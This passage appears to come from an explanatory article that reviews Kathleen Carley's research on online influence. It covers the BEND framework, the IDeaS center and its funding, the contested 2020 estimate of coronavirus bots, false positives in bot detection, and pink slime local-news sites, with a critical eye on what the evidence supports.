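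BEND does not remove this difficulty, because Carley's definition of an influence campaign includes the intent to alter communities and people's positions in them, while her software can only find that a message is consistent with a tactic. An enthusiastic photographer who introduces five others in one post creates the same ties as the bot in Ukraine. Identifying an account as a bot does not establish intent either. Beskow and Carley point out that some bots send disaster warnings, and that many accounts are partly human and partly automated.

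In her June 2019 talk, Carley said that Russian bots and users had joined both sides of arguments to make each side angrier. Such a pattern across accounts can be better evidence of an aim to divide people than any single post, because sincere supporters rarely argue for both sides. But the inference works only if the analyst can show that the same operator controls accounts on both sides, and public posts alone may not reveal that.

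Problems with platform data make this harder. In her slides for the talk, Carley (2019) complained that platforms decide who can do what kind of science, often release only samples with unknown biases, and change what they store. Researchers then struggle to repeat one another's studies.

Carley's 2020 paper lists motive as one of seven areas that need more research. She names money, boredom, personal influence and a wish to polarize society as possible motives. Her student Matthew Hicks has since proposed detecting BEND tactics by their effects in a doctoral thesis. This could show more reliably that a group grew or split, but it would not establish whether anyone had planned the change.

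### The founding of IDeaS

Carnegie Mellon announced the Center for Informed Democracy and Social Cybersecurity, or IDeaS, on July 22, 2019. The John S. and James L. Knight Foundation, which supports journalism and civic life, gave $5 million over six years. The grant was part of nearly $50 million that the foundation was spending on research into technology and democracy, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *$5M Knight Foundation Investment Creates Center To Fight Online Disinformation* (2019). Carley became director, and her co-directors were Douglas Sicker, head of engineering and public policy, and David Danks, head of philosophy.

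The center aimed to widen research on disinformation, connect the more than 2,000 people working on it, and educate journalists and policymakers. The Knight money would pay for graduate fellowships and an annual conference. The center drew on CASOS and on CyLab, the university's security and privacy institute. Its first students continued projects already under way on campus.

"We are in the middle of a social media war," Carley said in the announcement. She said that other countries and non-state groups were shaping what Americans read and whom they talked to, and that the United States lacked the tools and policies to respond. The announcement also claims, without citing a study, that bots in recent elections in the United States, Sweden, Germany and the United Kingdom caused people in the groups they targeted to stop listening to outside information and begin to act on emotion. The following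 year, Carley listed the effectiveness of such campaigns among the questions that still needed research.

That summer she told NEXTpittsburgh that "we need new laws and new policies" to protect people from undue influence, and that countries should consider the problem globally as well as nationally. She expected new rules to come but thought technology would change so fast that the internet would stay "Wild West-ish for quite a while".

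Carley did not say in the interview what the laws should contain. Any such law would have to separate undue influence from ordinary persuasion, which again raises the problem of intent. Beskow and Carley had also warned that every law they knew of to control online information involved some censorship. They wrote that if platforms had to let users flag false stories, bots could flag true ones. In the 2020 paper, Carley still treated which policies and laws were needed as a research question.

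### Training

Much of the center's practical work is training, and its largest training project, Project OMEN, aims to teach people through immersive games how others influence them on social media. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *About Our Research*, trainees learn to recognize bots, trolls, state-sponsored accounts, extremist recruitment and the BEND tactics, and to respond more effectively. The collaborators include the Office of Naval Research, the Air Force Research Laboratory and private companies. Carley's vita lists an OMEN course for the US military's European Command in 2021 and assessments at Camp Pendleton in California and Camp Smith in Hawaii in 2023.

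In the last two weeks of March 2025, the center helped run an exercise called TOTO in Orlando, Florida, for participants from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used BEND to look for disinformation in a live feed of social media posts. Carnegie Mellon University's *IDeaS in the News* reports that all the data were synthetic for the first time and that the university had created them.

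Hicks's thesis describes tools that can produce such material. In a program called AESOP, a planner sets up events, accounts and competing narratives, along with news articles of chosen credibility. Two agent-based models, SynTel and SynX, then use large language models to write the posts and simulate how the accounts interact. The university's report does not name the software behind the Orlando exercise.

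The designer of synthetic data knows which accounts are bots and what each campaign is meant to achieve, which is rarely known for real data. Trainees can therefore find out whether they have inferred the intent correctly. The university's report on the exercise gives no scores. Even good scores would show only that people could spot tactics in data designed around BEND, and real campaigns may look different.

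Carley also has a commercial interest in this work. She heads Carley Technologies, also known as Netanomics, which supplies software based on BEND. According to Navy SBIR, the Navy's small-business research program, the technology had been used in military exercises by 2021, and in 2022 the company won a contract with the Navy's center for aviation training systems. The contract shows that the Navy found the software useful enough to buy, but it is not a test of the framework's accuracy.

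### Funding and standing in late 2026

The six years from the announcement ended in July 2025. The university's pages on IDeaS do not identify who has funded the center since then or indicate whether the Knight Foundation renewed its grant. The foundation has continued to support similar work elsewhere. Emma Spiro, a researcher at the University of Washington, lists $3 million from Knight for that university's Center for an Informed Public for 2026 to 2029. The IDeaS research page lists the Office of Naval Research and other partners that support particular projects, but it gives no amounts or end dates. The center's core funding in late 2026 is therefore unknown.

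The center is still active. Its blog had new posts as late as July 2026, and a December 2025 post extends BEND from social media accounts to networks of linked websites. Carnegie Mellon University's *IDeaS Center Directors* now lists Carley and Mark Kamlet, an economist and former provost, but no longer lists Sicker or Danks.

IDeaS held its annual conference in Pittsburgh on October 12–14, 2026, with fees of $300 to $500. The program in Carnegie Mellon University's *2026 IDeaS Conference* lists media partners but no financial sponsor. The conference focused mainly on how to govern artificial intelligence and online platforms, with panels on elections, legal liability, the workplace and children's use of AI companions. The program included a talk by Carley on generating realistic information environments, the kind of material the Orlando trainees had worked with.

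## Studies of bots and imitation local news

On May 20, 2020, ten months after Carnegie Mellon announced IDeaS, Carley's group reported that nearly half of the Twitter accounts discussing the coronavirus were probably bots. The group had not yet published the study, so other researchers had no paper to check the figure against.

### The coronavirus announcement

The group had collected more than 200 million tweets about the virus since January. According to Michigan Public's *Researchers* (2020), an NPR story, about 45% came from accounts that behaved more like computers than people. Using a program called BotHunter, the group flagged accounts that tweeted more than a person could or claimed to be in several countries within a few hours. The group also considered an account's followers and how often others mentioned it. Carley said her team looked for bursts of simultaneous tweets and identical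 hashtags or wording.

The researchers found bots spreading more than 100 false stories, including claims that hospitals were being filled with mannequins and that 5G towers were linked to the virus. Carley said bot activity was up to twice what her team had predicted from earlier disasters, crises and elections. She said it looked like "a propaganda machine" that matched Russian and Chinese practice, but that proving this would take enormous resources.

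News outlets used "nearly half" to describe different things. NPR's headline applied it to accounts, while its text gave 45% as a share of tweets. CNN's *Twitter accounts discussing 'reopening America' may be bots, research finds* applied it to accounts in the narrower debate over ending lockdowns. Bots' share of accounts can be very different from their share of tweets. If 22 of 100 accounts are bots, and each bot sends three tweets while each human sends one, bots make up 22% of the accounts but send 66 of the 144 tweets, or 46%.

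Fox Business' *Twitter bots propel coronavirus reopening discussion* adds that bots made up 82% of the 50 most influential retweeters and 62% of the top 1,000. It also attributes 34% of the tweets about "reopening America" to definite bots and 66% to accounts that were possibly humans with automated help. Those shares total 100%, which would leave no tweets from people tweeting without automation, so perhaps they cover only accounts that the software had already flagged.

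Twitter (now X) replied that people use the word "bot" for everything from automated accounts to individuals who want to stay anonymous or avoid posting a photo. It said that not all automation broke its rules, and that powerful people could use the label to discredit their critics. Twitter's point about anonymity has some merit, because Carley's advice to look out for typos and suspicious usernames or profile pictures would flag some of the people Twitter described.

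### False positives

A bot detector gives each account a score, and the researcher chooses a cut-off above which an account counts as a bot. Some humans will score above it. If b is the true share of bots, s the share of bots that the detector catches and f the share of humans it flags by mistake, then

share flagged = b × s + (1 − b) × f

As a hypothetical example, if 5% of accounts in a discussion are bots, a detector that catches 90% of bots but also flags 20% of humans will flag 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23.5% of all accounts. About four-fifths of the flagged accounts will be human. A researcher who doesn't know how often the detector flags humans can't tell this discussion from one in which 23.5% of accounts are bots.

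Two pairs of researchers tested how often such mistakes happen with Botometer, a detector from outside Carley's group that many academic studies use. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tracked the scores of 4,134 accounts already known to be bots or humans for three months, in English and German. They found the scores imprecise, especially when the language changed. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, inspected hundreds of accounts that peer-reviewed studies had counted as bots and found no bots among them.

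Neither pair tested BotHunter, so their results do not refute the 2020 figure. Gallwitz and Kreil also had a narrower target, automated accounts that malicious actors run to manipulate opinion. A detector that flagged an automatic feed of infection numbers would be correct by Carley's standard but not by theirs. Their work still shows why a detector needs testing on known accounts before anyone relies on its totals, and the news reports of the 2020 announcement mention no such test.

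In *What is a Social Media Bot?*, Ng and Carley (2025) cite experiments in which people could not reliably tell bots from humans. Carley helped run one of them. In another, security students did little better than guess. Gallwitz and Kreil, who inspected accounts by eye, may therefore have missed some bots. Detectors are affected by the same problem because they learn from accounts that someone has already labeled.

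Carley's later studies give their cut-offs for classifying an account as a bot. In *Social-Cyber Maneuvers During the COVID-19 Vaccine Initial Rollout*, a study of vaccine tweets, Blane, Bellutta and Carley (2022) counted an account as a bot only if BotHunter gave a probability of 75% or more. They accepted that they would miss some bots in order to flag fewer humans. Lynnette Ng, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, worked with Carley and Dawn Robertson on how much data a detector needs before its classifications become stable. Ng and Carley took their own cut-off of 0.7 from a longitudinal study of that question. Stable scores keep an account from switching between bot and human from one day to the next, but a detector can still be consistently wrong about the same account.

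### Comparing bots with humans

Ng and Carley's comparison, which also appeared in *Scientific Reports*, covers about 5 billion tweets by some 200 million accounts from 2018 to 2021. The tweets concern seven events or topics: elections in Asia, Canada and the United States; two superhero films; the coronavirus; and the campaign to reopen America.

They define a bot as an automated account that creates, distributes or collects content, or that forms or dissolves relationships. These two parts, content and relationships, match the two halves of BEND. Unlike many earlier definitions, which treated bots as malicious, this one does not specify a bot's purpose.

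On average, 21.9% of accounts were bots, with a peak of 43% in the 2020 US election. Ng and Carley suggest treating 20% as normal and a higher share as a sign that bot operators are interested in the event.

| | Bots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Posting habits | More tweets per hour, hashtags, mentions and retweets | More replies, quotes, pictures and videos |
| Language | More abuse and swearing | More first-person pronouns and positive words |
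| Accounts stating an identity, such as "fan" or "mother" | 21.4% | 27.0% |
| Share of contacts who are bots | 9.7% | 7.3% |

Bots kept more closely than humans did to topics that matched the identity in their profile. In a sample of the most active accounts from the Asian elections, the bots' contacts formed a star around a center, while the humans' contacts branched out like a tree.

Some of these differences result partly from how BotHunter identifies bots. According to Blane and colleagues, it considers an account's followers, its age, and the timing and content of its tweets. Accounts selected partly by how they tweet will tweet differently from the rest, whether or not they are automated.

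People usually associate with others like themselves, which was the starting point of Carley's early theory. Ng and Carley argue that bots break this pattern because 90% of their contacts are human, and that the bots may be trying to influence people. But humans had even more human contacts, and bots had a slightly higher share of bot contacts than humans did. A simpler explanation is that most accounts worth replying to or retweeting belong to people.

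Ng and Carley's 21.9% is a share of accounts, while the 45% from 2020 is, at least in NPR's text, a share of tweets, so the newer figure does not correct the older one. The 21.9% is also an average over seven events that gives a film the same weight as the pandemic, and the news reports do not give the cut-off behind the 2020 figure. Still, the US election had the highest share of bot accounts, at 43%, so neither pandemic dataset exceeded that. *Social Bots' Role in the COVID-19 Pandemic Discussion on Twitter*, a separate study, classed 22% of about 45,600 accounts as bots. If "nearly half" referred to accounts, it was probably too high.

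Ng and Carley add that BotHunter still classified about 20% of accounts as bots in data from 2023 to 2025, which they take as a sign that it still works. But a detector that wrongly flagged a fifth of humans would give the same steady result. Their book, *Bots, Bias and Influence*, is listed for 2026.

### Pink slime sites

Carley's other recent subject is pink slime sites, which present partisan or mass-produced content as independent local news. The name comes from a meat by-product. Since 2004, more than 2,000 local newspapers in the United States have closed, and Americans trust local news more than national news. The largest operator, Metric Media, runs about a thousand sites. Software generates many of its articles and can, for example, fetch the weather for any zip code.

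Lepird, Ng and Carley (2025), in *Trends of Pink Slime Journalism Advertisement Expenditure and Spread on Facebook*, studied five such operators, two conservative and three liberal. They collected 14,581 ads that 310 pages had run, using Facebook's public library of political ads. The ads linked to 383 web domains, most of them pink slime sites. Three of the five operators had bought ads: Metric Media, which leans right, and Courier and American Independent, which lean left. Carnegie Mellon publicized the study on October 27, 2026.

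| Year | Total spending | Courier's part | Ad views (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $21,713 | $495 | 1.3 |
| 2019 | $200,067 | $166,347 | 16.1 |
| 2020 | $1,118,763 | $910,159 | 105.8 |
| 2021 | $158,883 | none found | 14.8 |
| 2022 | $731,752 | none found | 43.8 |
| 2023 | $544,398 | $996 | 18.7 |
| 2024 | $7,952,185 | $6,909,697 | 328.2 |

Spending in 2024 was seven times that of 2020, but Courier accounted for 87% of it, so the rise mainly reflects one organization's decision. Metric Media's spending also grew, from about $209,000 in 2020 to $977,000 in 2024, while posts on its own Facebook pages fell from 392,849 in 2020 to 4,735 in the first eight months of 2024.

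The data for 2022 look incomplete. In October 2022, NewsGuard's *Misinformation Monitor* (2022) counted $2.33 million of Courier ads on Facebook and Instagram since January, in the same ad library where Lepird and colleagues found none. Adding this would raise the 2022 total above $3 million, nearly three times the 2020 figure. Spending would still rise in election years, but the midterms would no longer rank third.

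Most of the money went to closely contested states, with North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Arizona at the top. Lepird and colleagues compared spending with eight facts about each state, such as its wealth, median age and number of large cities. Only the margin of the 2020 presidential vote had a statistically significant correlation with spending (−0.52 in both 2022 and 2024), which was higher where the margin was smaller. Some ads reused the same text with a different state's name and inflation rate.

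Women made up most of the audience for ads from American Independent (70%) and Courier (57%), and most viewers of both were under 55. Metric Media's ads reached slightly more men than women, and over half their viewers were 55 or older. Who saw the ads depended on Facebook's delivery system as well as the buyers' choices.

Lepird and colleagues also conclude that advertising increased the number of Facebook group posts linking to the sites, which they treat as a sign of spontaneous sharing. The evidence for this effect is weak. Ad spending accounts for about 35% of the variation in group posts across the sites, and a popular site might attract both more advertising and more sharing. Just over half of the group posts (21,878 of 43,357) linked to sites run by Star, an operator for which they found no ads. It is also unclear how spontaneous the sharing was, since the university's announcement,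 *Stealth Partisan Outlets Exploit Trust in Local Journalism* (Williams, 2026), quotes Ng describing groups as an easy way for these companies to reach local people.

### Effects on beliefs and on attention

Lepird and colleagues measured spending, views and posts, but not what readers believed. Carley went further in an interview with Williams, saying that "there's a potential for a disproportionate effect on people's attitudes and beliefs". Trust in local news is a good reason to suspect such an effect, but the most relevant experiment gives it little support. Katherine Haenschen ran Facebook ads in Texas during the 2018 midterms, and Lepird and colleagues report that only one set, about abortion rights and women's health care in a competitive district, significantly raised turnout.

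Carley has made similar claims about bots and polarization. In 2020 her team said that the coronavirus tweets seemed designed to divide Americans. Ng and Carley found that bots used more emotional language than humans in the US and Canadian elections, and they call this a deliberate attempt to polarize. Language alone can't establish the bot operators' purpose or whether anyone became more hostile as a result.

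Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, looked for such a change by surveying 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 election and checking which Russian posts had appeared in each person's feed. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and strong Republicans, who already tended to favor Trump, saw the most. In the last month of the campaign, the average user saw about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

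Large totals can mislead in the same way on Facebook. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 49 networks of accounts that hid who ran them. Ben Nimmo, whose list of tactics Carley expanded into BEND, is one of the researchers. The networks reached at least 37 million American adults on Facebook. But among people who saw any of this material in the 41 days before the election, it made up an average of 0.3% of the political content they viewed.

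A campaign can also succeed without persuading anyone, if it changes what people talk about. Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), working at Clemson University, tested this in *State-sponsored agenda setting* by studying the Russian campaign Storm-1516. Between July 2023 and December 2024, the campaign spread 11 false stories about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, or his wife. The researchers could track each story because it contained words that people rarely used about the couple, such as "Bugatti". They compared the four weeks before a story appeared with the weeks after it.

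In the first week, an average of 7.6% of the posts about Zelensky on X contained a story's keywords, up from almost none. The share of posts that accused him of any corruption rose from about 10% to 17%, so the stories did not simply replace older accusations. Related Google searches rose too. Most of the effect disappeared within two or three weeks, but the campaign kept releasing new stories. Warren and colleagues estimate that over the 18 months, corruption took up about a tenth more of the conversation than it otherwise would have.

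This is much better evidence of an effect than a count of bots or ads. But it depends on nothing else having caused the increases in those weeks, and someone who searches for a story may well doubt that story. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill said the campaign aimed to change the conversation rather than beliefs, partly because politicians may mistake what people discuss for what they think. Warren and colleagues also argue that studies like Eady and colleagues' miss indirect effects, since people often hear a story secondhand.

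The Clemson results support Carley's broader view that manipulation works on communities and their conversations as well as on individuals. They give less support to her emphasis on bots. Storm-1516 relied on paid influencers, and a French government investigation found no widespread use of bot networks. When the Clemson researchers left out the accounts with the fewest followers, which are more likely to be bots, the effects were as large or larger.

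Carley's group has measured one change over time, in the size of a community rather than its beliefs. Blane and colleagues counted 47,566 anti-vaccine accounts on Twitter when the Pfizer vaccine arrived in December 2020 and 19,519 six weeks later. They attribute the drop to Twitter's stricter rules on vaccine misinformation. However, the later classifications were less certain, with the software's average confidence falling from 85% to 67%. People who lose an account may also keep their opinions.

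### Carley's views on AI

In 2019, the year IDeaS opened, Carley said AI is "not going to solve everything". Her later work is consistent with this. BotHunter is a machine-learning program, but Ng and Carley warn against banning every account such software flags, because some of the accounts will belong to people. They would rather prohibit bots from using abusive language, and want randomized trials before that becomes policy. They also see uses for bots, such as repeating disaster warnings without distortion.

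Ng and Carley expected simple bots to survive alongside AI-run ones, since an account that only retweets the news doesn't need a language model, while bots that hold conversations would gain more from one. To see whether BotHunter could still detect AI-run bots, the researchers had three small language models write 20 tweets each about the coronavirus. The average score was 0.69. A tweet with that score would just pass as human at their cut-off of 0.7 but count as a bot's at the 0.5 that many other studies use. The test covered only 60 tweets, and operators can now use far more capable models.

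By October 2026 the concern also covered articles. Williams reports that the researchers think more of the machine-made articles on pink slime sites look human-written as AI improves. Carley accepts automation for some reporting, and told Williams that "you don't need a journalist" to report sports scores. She objects that the sites also run national stories and make them look local by adding a picture of someone from the area.
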